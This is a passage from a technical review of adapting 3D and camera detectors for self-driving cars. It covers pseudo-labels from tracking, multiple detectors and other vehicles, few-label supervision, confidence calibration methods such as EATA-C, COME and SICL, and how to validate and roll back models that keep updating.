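### Later frames and other detectors

Suppose a detector gives a pole a 0.9 probability of being a pedestrian. If it trains on its own pseudo-label, "pedestrian", a gradient step of size 1 raises the logit by 0.1 and makes the error worse. A "no pedestrian" label from another source lowers the logit by 0.9. One correct outside label can therefore outweigh up to eight equally weighted wrong pseudo-labels, and the correction is largest when the detector is most confident in its error.

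Later frames of the same drive are one source of such labels. *Exploiting Playbacks in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Object Detection* (2021) generates them while the car is parked by replaying recorded lidar scans, tracking each object through the sequence, and using the track to fill in missing boxes and improve poor ones. A car 60 metres away may return too few laser pulses to be detected. If it is close enough for a well-fitted box four seconds later, the track can supply the box missing from the earlier scan, which ST3D's score thresholds can't do.

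Tracking helps most with intermittent errors. If the detector mistakes a pole for a pedestrian in nearly every scan, the pole produces a steady track, and the system may even add the false pedestrian to the few scans where the detector had correctly left it out.

Repeated drives on the same route can expose a pole mistaken for a pedestrian, because the pole is there every time and a pedestrian usually is not. Ma, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Distributed Eyes*, point out that a company can record many such drives, but an individual car may not have them.

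MS3D (2023) combines detectors trained on different datasets and uses information from neighbouring scans. It groups the boxes that seem to describe the same object and, for properties such as length, takes the value around which the predictions cluster. If three detectors estimate a car's length at 4.7, 4.0 and 3.9 metres, the average is 4.2 metres but the cluster is near 4.0, so a detector trained on large American cars has little influence on the result. The combined boxes become pseudo-labels for training a single detector, so the car doesn't need to run all of them.

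Agreement is strong evidence only if the detectors make different mistakes. If two detectors each mistake a certain kind of pole for a pedestrian with probability p, and their errors have a correlation r, both are wrong with probability

p² + r p(1 − p)

If each detector is wrong with probability p = 0.10, the probability that both are wrong is 1% when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1, in which case the second detector adds nothing. Detectors trained on different datasets can still share a labelling convention or an architecture, and all of them receive the same few laser returns from a distant object. In the car example, if two of the three detectors were trained on American data, they would move the cluster to the wrong length.

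### Other vehicles' views

A second vehicle can see the back of a pole, or a pedestrian hidden behind a van. In *Learning from Distributed Eyes*, nearby vehicles send parts of their internal lidar features to the car that is learning. That car combines them with its own features, detects objects from the combined set, and uses the resulting boxes as pseudo-labels to train its own single-vehicle detector.

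The radio link can't carry everything in time, so the method, LDE, divides the area into cells and estimates what each vehicle could add:

gain = max(neighbour's score − learner's score, 0)

The learner requests the cells with the largest gain per unit of transmission time until it reaches a limit of 300 milliseconds. If the learner scores a hidden cyclist at 0.1 and a neighbour scores the cyclist at 0.8, the gain is 0.7. If the learner mistakes a pole for a pedestrian with a score of 0.9 and the neighbour scores it at 0.1, the gain is zero, although the neighbour could correct the mistake. The rule therefore prioritises objects the learner has missed over its confident false detections.

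LDE then removes labels for objects the learner couldn't have seen. It shrinks each box slightly and checks whether a straight line from the learner's lidar reaches it without hitting a nearer object. Training starts with boxes above 0.75 confidence and later adds those above 0.50 and 0.25.

Ma and colleagues trained the source detector on one simulated dataset and adapted it to V2X-Sim, another simulation with five vehicles, and to DAIR-V2X, real scans from a car and a roadside sensor. They started from two versions of the detector, one more accurate than the other. DOtA (2025) builds labels from the positions and shapes that connected vehicles report about themselves. The scores are average precision at an overlap of 0.5 (%):

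| Method | V2X-Sim: weaker start | Stronger start | DAIR-V2X: weaker start | Stronger start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 49.1 | 60.3 | 41.2 | 50.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | 45.8 | 58.4 | 35.3 | 46.8 |
| Shared detections used directly | 37.7 | 51.2 | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| DOtA | 55.4 | 68.0 | 45.8 | 58.8 |
| LDE | 55.2 | 71.3 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
| LDE, no communication limit | 61.7 | 75.7 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
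| Supervised | 81.8 | 82.3 | 65.8 | 66.3 |

LDE improved on the source model in every setting, and with the stronger starting point on real scans it came within three points of supervised training. More viewpoints don't automatically help, however, because using another system's shared detections directly made the model worse in all four settings. In three of them, it did more harm than ordinary self-training.

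The visibility check accounts for much of the difference. Without it, LDE's score on V2X-Sim with the stronger start fell from 71.3% to 55.5%, below the source model's. If a car has no laser returns from a cyclist hidden behind a van, even a correct box around the cyclist is a bad label, because it trains the detector to predict objects where it has no data.

Only about half of LDE's labels on the real scans were correct at an overlap of 0.5, though this was better than the 45% for the source model and 35% for ordinary self-training. The vehicles also use features from detectors with the same training, so they may all misjudge an unfamiliar type of vehicle in the same way. A second viewpoint helps with hidden objects and sparse returns, but it is less likely to correct such shared mistakes.

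### A few human labels

Human annotators don't share the detector's training, and a small number of their labels can go a long way. Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026), in *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, labelled a random 5% of the target images and added an ordinary supervised loss to four existing self-training methods. They left everything else unchanged:

total loss = self-training loss + average loss on labelled images

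The tests adapt a camera detector from Cityscapes to artificial fog and to real daytime images from BDD100K (average precision at an overlap of 0.5, %):

| Method | Fog: no labels | 5% labelled | BDD100K: no labels | 5% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | 46.5 | 52.9 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| LPU | 48.7 | 53.4 | 21.1 | 39.4 |
| LPLD | 47.0 | 55.3 | 28.5 | 38.1 |
| DDT | 53.7 | 58.7 | 34.8 | 48.4 |

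The source model scored 32.6% in fog and 26.2% on BDD100K, while a detector trained with all the target labels scored 62.5% and 58.0%. On BDD100K, LPU made the source model worse without labels but improved it by 13 points with them. In fog, 1% of the labels (about 30 images) raised DDT from 53.7% to 55.4%, and 10% raised it to 59.9%.

The losses on labelled and unlabelled images are averaged separately, so when 5% of the images are labelled, each labelled image has roughly 19 times the weight of an unlabelled one. This gives the correct labels a good chance of outweighing repeated errors in the pseudo-labels.

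Zhang and colleagues then tested ten ways of using the same labels to steer the self-training, in addition to the supervised loss. Some adjusted the confidence thresholds, others restored boxes that the teacher had rejected, and the rest controlled how the model balanced the two losses or updated the teacher. None was consistently better than the supervised loss alone.

Setting thresholds by their measured precision on the labelled images raised the PETS result in fog by 3.7 points but lowered the DDT result on BDD100K by 3.6. Restoring rejected boxes lowered DDT's score in fog by five points, and its precision for trains fell from 49.4% to 20.4%. A few dozen or a few hundred images contain few examples of rare classes, so a rule learned from them can be wrong and then affect thousands of pseudo-labels. With direct supervision, each human label affects training only through its own image.

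The steering methods also became less useful as the number of labels grew. For DDT in fog, their average effect compared with direct supervision was +0.1 points with 1% of the images labelled and about −0.8 with 10%. The main comparison doesn't include a detector trained only on the labelled images, so it doesn't show how much the self-training still contributed.

Human labels can also omit objects that the sensor fails to capture. These tests add artificial fog to clear-weather Cityscapes photographs that annotators had already labelled, so the labels include objects that the fog hides. Someone labelling photographs taken in real fog with the same camera would miss some of the pedestrians that the detector misses.

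## Correcting and monitoring the confidence of an adapting model

Engineers can improve an adapted model's confidence by changing the loss it trains on or by recomputing its scores after each prediction. Both approaches have lowered ECE in image classification, but the studies below report no calibration results for driving images. Both also use the model's own predictions to detect its mistakes, so they can miss an error the model makes every time.

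### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling, the usual correction for a fixed classifier, divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Engineers choose the temperature T on labelled source images. A value above 1 lowers confidence and a value below 1 raises it, but the predicted class never changes.

The invented example below has two classes. The daylight model needs a temperature of 1.34 to bring its confidence down from 0.95 to its accuracy of 0.90:

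| Condition | Original confidence | Accuracy | Confidence with T = 1.34 | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.34 |
| Fog, before adaptation | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 3.48 |
| Fog, after adaptation | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 5.42 |
| Night | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The fog changes the softmax temperature needed for calibration, and adaptation changes it again. At night the model is underconfident, so using the temperature fitted in daylight makes its calibration worse. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* found both kinds of change in real networks.

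Finding a new temperature for the fog normally requires labelled fog images. PseudoCal avoids this by fitting the temperature on artificial examples made by blending images. TransCal uses importance-weighted labelled source data to estimate the calibration error on target data. Both methods still apply one temperature to a whole set of predictions, so if a two-class model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to both a correctly classified pixel and a misclassified one, no temperature can give them different confidences.

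### EATA-C trains for agreement

EATA-C changes the adaptation loss so that it no longer consists mainly of entropy. Tan and colleagues obtain two predictions for each image: ŷ from the full network, and ŷ_sub from a sub-network that skips a random selection of layers. The consistency loss is

ŷ_fuse = (ŷ + (1 − p) ŷ_sub) / (2 − p)

consistency loss = KL(ŷ_sub ‖ ŷ_fuse)

where KL measures how far the first prediction is from the second, and p is a constant that sets how much of the sub-network's own prediction goes into the target. The loss treats ŷ as fixed, so its gradient moves the sub-network towards the full network and not the reverse. The two share their weights, so the update also changes the full network.

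A second term adjusts the entropy H of the sub-network's prediction:

entropy term = C · H(ŷ_sub)

C is 1 if the two predictions have the same leading class and −1 if they don't. Minimising this term therefore sharpens the prediction when the labels agree and flattens it when they differ. The total is

loss = S · (consistency loss + α · entropy term) + β · weight penalty

where α and β set the strengths. S is 1 for predictions that pass EATA's two filters and 0 for the rest, and the weight penalty is EATA's penalty on moving important weights.

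Suppose the full network gives a foggy pixel probabilities of 0.60 for pole, 0.30 for pedestrian and 0.10 for vegetation, and the sub-network gives 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. With p = 0.5, the target is about 0.52, 0.38 and 0.10. The consistency loss moves the sub-network towards "pole", while the entropy term flattens its prediction because the two networks predict different labels. If the sub-network had given the same probabilities as the full network, the consistency loss would be zero, but the entropy term would still raise the probability of pole. EATA-C therefore reinforces a mistake that both networks make, although less directly than Tent does.

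The table compares EATA-C with EATA. On ImageNet-C, neither method returned to the source weights between corruptions (all values in %):

| Test | EATA accuracy | EATA-C accuracy | Source ECE | EATA ECE | EATA-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet | 48.4 | 49.5 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet-C, ViT | 62.6 | 66.7 | 7.5 | 14.6 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet-R, ResNet | 44.9 | 47.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
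| ImageNet-R, ViT | 58.2 | 64.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 3.9 |

EATA-C cut EATA's ECE on ImageNet-C by about 60% and was more accurate in all four tests. On the ResNet, updating only the normalisation statistics gave a lower ECE on ImageNet-C (2.7%), but accuracy was only 33.7%. On the ViT, EATA-C improved ECE on average but had a higher ECE than the source model on 5 of the 15 corruptions, including brightening (3.3% against 2.1%) and reduced contrast (5.4% against 2.3%). The source model was already well calibrated on those images.

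Tan and colleagues tested the parts separately on the ViT, returning to the source weights before each corruption:

| Version | Accuracy, % | ECE, % | Training passes per 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy term only | 53.4 | 4.1 | 50,000 |
| Consistency loss only | 65.6 | 3.3 | 50,000 |
| Both | 65.9 | 2.5 | 50,000 |
| Both, with weight penalty | 66.4 | 2.6 | 50,000 |
| Full EATA-C, with filters | 65.9 | 3.3 | 32,364 |

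The consistency loss accounts for nearly all the accuracy. The entropy term contributes to calibration. Used alone, it reached about the same accuracy as Tent with less than half of Tent's 8.8% ECE. The filters save a third of the training but raise ECE, so omitting them could be worthwhile in a car with spare computing power. Without resets, the full method's ECE rose from 3.3% to 5.1%.

EATA-C also avoided the late decline that Tan and colleagues saw in Tent on separate evaluation images. Its accuracy and calibration stayed stable after the consistency loss converged. With an efficient implementation and a strict entropy filter, EATA-C processed 50,000 images in 402 seconds on an older graphics card (about 8 milliseconds per image), compared with 518 seconds for Tent.

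The method needs a network that still works when it skips layers. Tan and colleagues trained their source models to do this, so a developer might have to retrain an existing driving model first. EATA-C's 61.6% mIoU on ACDC shows that it can segment street scenes in bad weather, but mIoU does not measure calibration.

### COME limits how far confidence can rise

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, keep entropy minimisation but apply it to a different set of numbers. For K classes with logits z, they compute

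S = Σ_k exp(z_k)

belief in class k: b_k = (exp(z_k) − 1) / S

uncertainty: u = K / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. These formulas treat the exponentials as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. The average of that distribution is the ordinary softmax, so COME can use an existing classifier without retraining it. The loss is

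loss = − Σ_k b_k log b_k − u log u

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the beliefs are 0.58, 0.15 and 0, and the uncertainty u is 0.27. The model can lower this loss by becoming certain of one class or by shifting all belief into u, which amounts to not choosing a class. A trained classifier's belief in its leading class usually starts far higher than its uncertainty, so minimising the loss tends to raise that belief.

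COME therefore adds a constraint that keeps u close to the source model's value. Zhang and colleagues implement it by holding the length of the logit vector fixed when they compute the gradient:

z = (z / ‖z‖) · ‖z‖_fixed

The loss then has no gradient towards scaling up all the logits, the shortcut that raises confidence without changing any prediction.

If the length really does stay at r, the highest possible softmax confidence is

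1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−r √(K/(K − 1))))

For the three logits above, r is about 2.24 and the limit is 0.89. If the source model's logits had been 4, 2 and 0, the limit would be 0.99. COME can therefore limit the confidence of a low-confidence source model, but an overconfident one can stay overconfident. Updates for other images can also change the length, because the model uses the same weights for every image.

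The published theorem gives a much weaker guarantee. Its upper limit on confidence is

1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−K/(u₀ − δ)))

where u₀ is the source model's uncertainty and δ the change allowed. Since u₀ is at most 1, the limit for 19 classes is never below 0.9999999, which rules out almost nothing.

The uncertainty value u can also be unreliable. Adding 2 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers u from 0.27 to 0.04 in the example. Ordinary classifier training depends only on the softmax, so it does not push u toward a meaningful value. A negative logit gives a negative belief, for which the logarithm in the loss is undefined.

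Zhang and colleagues put COME's loss into existing methods and tested them on ImageNet-C with a ViT. They report a false-positive rate instead of ECE. Under their definition, wrong predictions are the positives, so the rate is the share of correct predictions that a threshold flags when it is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones. Lower is better (%):

| Method and protocol | Accuracy: entropy | COME | False positives: entropy | COME |
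|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, one corruption at a time | 52.8 | 61.2 | 70.1 | 66.5 |
| SAR, one corruption at a time | 54.2 | 64.2 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| EATA, one corruption at a time | 62.1 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 63.8 |
| Tent, no resets | 59.8 | 63.2 | 71.8 | 67.1 |
| SAR, no resets | 30.4 | 65.1 | 80.8 | 65.7 |
| EATA, no resets | 65.2 | 66.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |

COME prevented failures more than it improved runs that were already going well. Nearly two thirds of COME's average gain with Tent came from snow and frost, where ordinary Tent scored 10.5% and 28.6%. The 35-point gain with SAR came from a run in which ordinary SAR collapsed to near 0% after frost. SAR didn't collapse in the similar test by Tan and colleagues, where it averaged 58.2%, so the gain may not be as large with other source models.

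In an ablation with Tent, the new entropy alone left accuracy at 52.7%, while the constraint alone raised it to 60.9%. Combining them raised accuracy only slightly further, to 61.2%, but accuracy on the worst corruption rose from 25.5% with the constraint alone to 51.7%, so both parts matter for stability.

The false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so these results are not evidence of good calibration. The ordering is also still poor. A threshold that catches 95% of Tent's errors also flags about two thirds of its correct predictions, with or without COME. Results were better when half the test images came from classes the model had never seen. COME then lowered Tent's average false-positive rate from 68.3% to 61.6%, which would be useful for a car that encounters unfamiliar objects.

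### Adapting only a few numbers

A more restrictive design freezes almost the whole model. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) add small layers to a network and train them before deployment to move the internal features of a corrupted image closer to those of a cleaner version. During use, the method adjusts only the strength of each added layer, which means 36 numbers in a ViT and 24 in CLIP, a model trained on image-text pairs. It tunes these numbers by minimising entropy on the current batch, then resets them before the next.

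The table gives ECE at the highest severity for the version trained with clean images (%):

| Model and benchmark | Source model | Added layers, fixed | Added layers, tuned online |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100-C | 10.1 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| ViT, ImageNet-C | 11.5 | 17.8 | 13.0 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100-C | 6.3 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-C | 4.1 | 4.5 | 12.9 |

Resets prevent accumulation here and very few parameters are adapted, yet entropy minimisation nearly tripled CLIP's calibration error on ImageNet-C. In the other three rows, it lowered the error. On ImageNet-C, both versions were less well calibrated than the unadapted model.

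Sabour and colleagues report much lower ECE than earlier adaptation methods, which had an ECE on ImageNet-C of 33.4% with the ViT and 18.0% with CLIP. In each comparison they use the better of their two versions, fixed or tuned, but an engineer would need labels to make that choice.

### Recomputing confidence from altered features

SICL, the method in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, replaces a model's confidence without changing its weights or predicted class. It is based on the assumption that a reliable prediction should stay the same when an image's style changes, such as its overall brightness or contrast.

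For each channel of the first layer's features f, SICL computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the image. It adds random noise to both and rebuilds the features:

μ′ = μ + δ ε₁, σ′ = σ + δ ε₂

f′ = σ′ · (f − μ)/σ + μ′

where ε₁ and ε₂ come from a standard normal distribution and δ is the standard deviation of μ across the current batch. After N such changes, the style score is the share of predictions that keep the original label ŷ:

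style score = (1/N) Σ_j 1[ŷ_j = ŷ]

A collapsed model would get a perfect style score, because it predicts the same class whatever it receives. SICL therefore makes a second set of variants in which it adds noise to the normalised features (f − μ)/σ, which carry the image's content. Its final confidence is

confidence = style score × (1 − share of content variants that keep the label)

If 18 of 20 style variants keep the label "pedestrian" and 16 of 20 content variants change it, the confidence is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. A model that labels everything "road" would keep its label in every variant and get a confidence of zero. The same rule would also lower the confidence of a correct "road" prediction when the road is clear enough to be recognised despite the content noise.

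SICL needs no backward passes but many forward ones. By its formulas, N = 20 means 20 style variants and 20 content variants, each of which passes through every layer after the first. If each pass takes 10 milliseconds and the processor runs them one at a time, they add 0.4 seconds per frame. In a test on CIFAR-100-C, N = 5 kept the average ECE below 10%, which would cut the added time to 0.1 seconds.

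The main comparison covers three networks and five adaptation methods, in 12 combinations. In the fixed stream, one corruption lasts for the whole run, and in the changing stream, corruptions alternate for varying lengths of time. Dropout here means averaging 20 predictions with 30% of the features switched off. The table gives average ECE (%), calculated from the 12 individual results because some of the printed averages don't match them:

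| Stream and benchmark | Fixed temperature | Dropout | TransCal | PseudoCal | SICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, CIFAR-10-C | 22.0 | 13.8 | 46.8 | 13.0 | 7.5 |
| Fixed, CIFAR-100-C | 14.2 | 13.1 | 25.3 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| Fixed, ImageNet-C | 18.4 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 14.2 | 10.4 |
| Changing, CIFAR-10-C | 18.3 | 15.9 | 48.1 | 15.4 | 6.8 |
| Changing, CIFAR-100-C | 44.4 | 12.4 | 37.3 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
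| Changing, ImageNet-C | 15.4 | 14.9 | 18.6 | 10.9 | 8.4 |

SICL had the lowest average in every row and the lowest ECE in 63 of the 72 individual comparisons. A fixed temperature did very badly on the changing CIFAR-100-C stream, but on the other two benchmarks it did slightly better when the corruption changed.

Several entries in the original table repeat in ways that are hard to explain. With the ViT, PseudoCal's two values (34.9% and 33.6%) are the same on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, as are SICL's (8.4% and 8.7%). On ImageNet-C, 10 of the 12 fixed-temperature values are identical in the two streams, although the models' accuracies differ. Some of these entries may be copying mistakes. SICL's lead is large and consistent enough that it probably doesn't depend on these entries, but the exact differences are unreliable.

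The comparison also has no row for the adapted models' uncorrected confidence, so it doesn't show how much SICL improves on it. The ECE values are averages over small batches, which inflates them.

SICL could work less well on a driving stream because δ depends on how much the images in a batch differ. Consecutive frames of one foggy street have similar channel means, so the style changes would be small and nearly every variant would keep its label. With a batch of one, δ would be zero. The experiments classified separate images, where this problem doesn't arise.

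Correcting the confidence afterwards doesn't change what the model learns unless the adaptation also uses the corrected scores. In one such test, SICL's scores replaced the original confidence scores in the filter of SoTTA, a method for streams that contain irrelevant images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C mixed with handwritten digits rose from 75.4% to 76.4%.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A car has no labels during a drive, so it can't measure its accuracy. AETTA (2024) estimates accuracy from how often the model's predictions change when dropout switches off part of the network. An engineer could stop the updates or restore the source model when the estimate falls too low.

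The simplest form of the idea uses the rate at which two random predictions disagree to estimate the error rate. Suppose that on a certain kind of foggy pixel, dropout gives "pole" 70% of the time and "pedestrian" 30% of the time. Two random predictions then disagree with probability 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.42. If 70% of those pixels are poles and the rest are pedestrians, a random prediction is also wrong 42% of the time, so the estimate is exact.

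If adaptation makes the model overconfident, so that it predicts "pole" 98% of the time, the disagreement falls to about 4% and the estimated accuracy is 96%. The pixels haven't changed, so a random prediction is still wrong about 31% of the time, which makes the true accuracy 69%. The estimate is accurate only while the random predictions are well calibrated, and adaptation tends to undermine that calibration.

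In the extreme case, a fully collapsed model labels every pixel "road" in every pass, so the disagreement is zero and the estimated accuracy is 100%, even though the model no longer finds pedestrians. The class-count trigger from Volpi and colleagues would detect the missing class if the source model still found it, and SICL's content variants would also expose this kind of collapse. Neither method would reliably detect an error on a single object, such as a pole that the model consistently mistakes for a pedestrian.

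Dropout can also cause disagreement for the wrong reason. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* argues that switching off features at random can remove information about the object itself. In its experiments, perturbing the content of the features produced more than four times the calibration error of perturbing their style.

A low accuracy estimate doesn't show whether to reset the adapted model. If estimated accuracy falls from 85% to 70% as a car enters fog, the images may have become harder, and a reset would discard useful adaptation. Making the same estimate for the frozen source model would help to separate the effect of the fog from that of the updates. The fog is the more likely cause if both estimates fall, while the updates are more likely to blame if only the adapted model's estimate falls.

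### Validating a model that keeps changing

A test before deployment covers one set of weights. A car that updates its model on every frame, at ten frames a second, produces 36,000 new sets of weights an hour, none of which have been tested.

*Test-time Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes 3D detectors on self-driving cars as normally fixed once deployed. Developers correct errors by collecting and labelling data, retraining the model and deploying it again, which takes days or weeks. That is too slow to correct errors during a foggy drive, but it gives developers time to test the new version.

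An adapting car could follow this cycle on a smaller scale. It would update a copy of the model in the background and use the copy only after it had passed a stored test. The test would need to measure recall and signed calibration error for each important class, using labelled images from several conditions, including clear daylight. With 300 images at 20 milliseconds each, testing one candidate would take 6 seconds, so the car could test a new version every few minutes but not after every frame.

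Such a test can detect forgetting and collapse, but it gives limited assurance about rare failures. A model that detects all 300 pedestrians in a stored set could still have a miss rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would pass about 5% of the time if misses were independent. The stored images also can't include the exact fog the car is driving through.

A frozen reference model covers some of that gap by processing the same live images as the adapted one. Large differences between them would warn of drift, but wouldn't show which model was right. A cautious planner could respond to any pedestrian that either model detects. Suppose the frozen model misses 20 of 100 pedestrians in fog and the adapted one misses 15. The planner would then miss only the pedestrians that both models miss, which could be anywhere from none to all 15. A large overlap is a real risk because the two models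 started out identical. The planner would also respond to false alarms from either model, and the car would have to run two networks.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model that passed the tests. Restoring the weights alone may not be enough. In CoTTA, for example, a restored student would keep learning from a teacher that still contained the bad updates. The car would also have to restore the earlier version's normalisation statistics, the optimiser's memory of past gradients and any temperature or score threshold. Snapshots take little storage for methods like Tent, which change few parameters, and more for methods that change them all.

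The *Test-time Correction* system avoids the problem of changing weights by storing image patches of objects that its 3D detector missed. The patches come from a 2D detector whose output differs from the 3D detector's, from a user's click or from a description of the road. An added module searches later frames for similar objects. On nuScenes, this raised mean average precision by 2.4 points for a single-camera detector and 9.7 points for a multi-camera one. In a test with changed conditions, the gain was 3.8 points.

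Zhang and colleagues designed the system to recover missed objects, not to correct confidence scores. Deleting the stored patches restores the original detector exactly, so rollback is simple. Validation still has to cover the patches, because a wrong patch can add false objects to later frames even though the weights never change.
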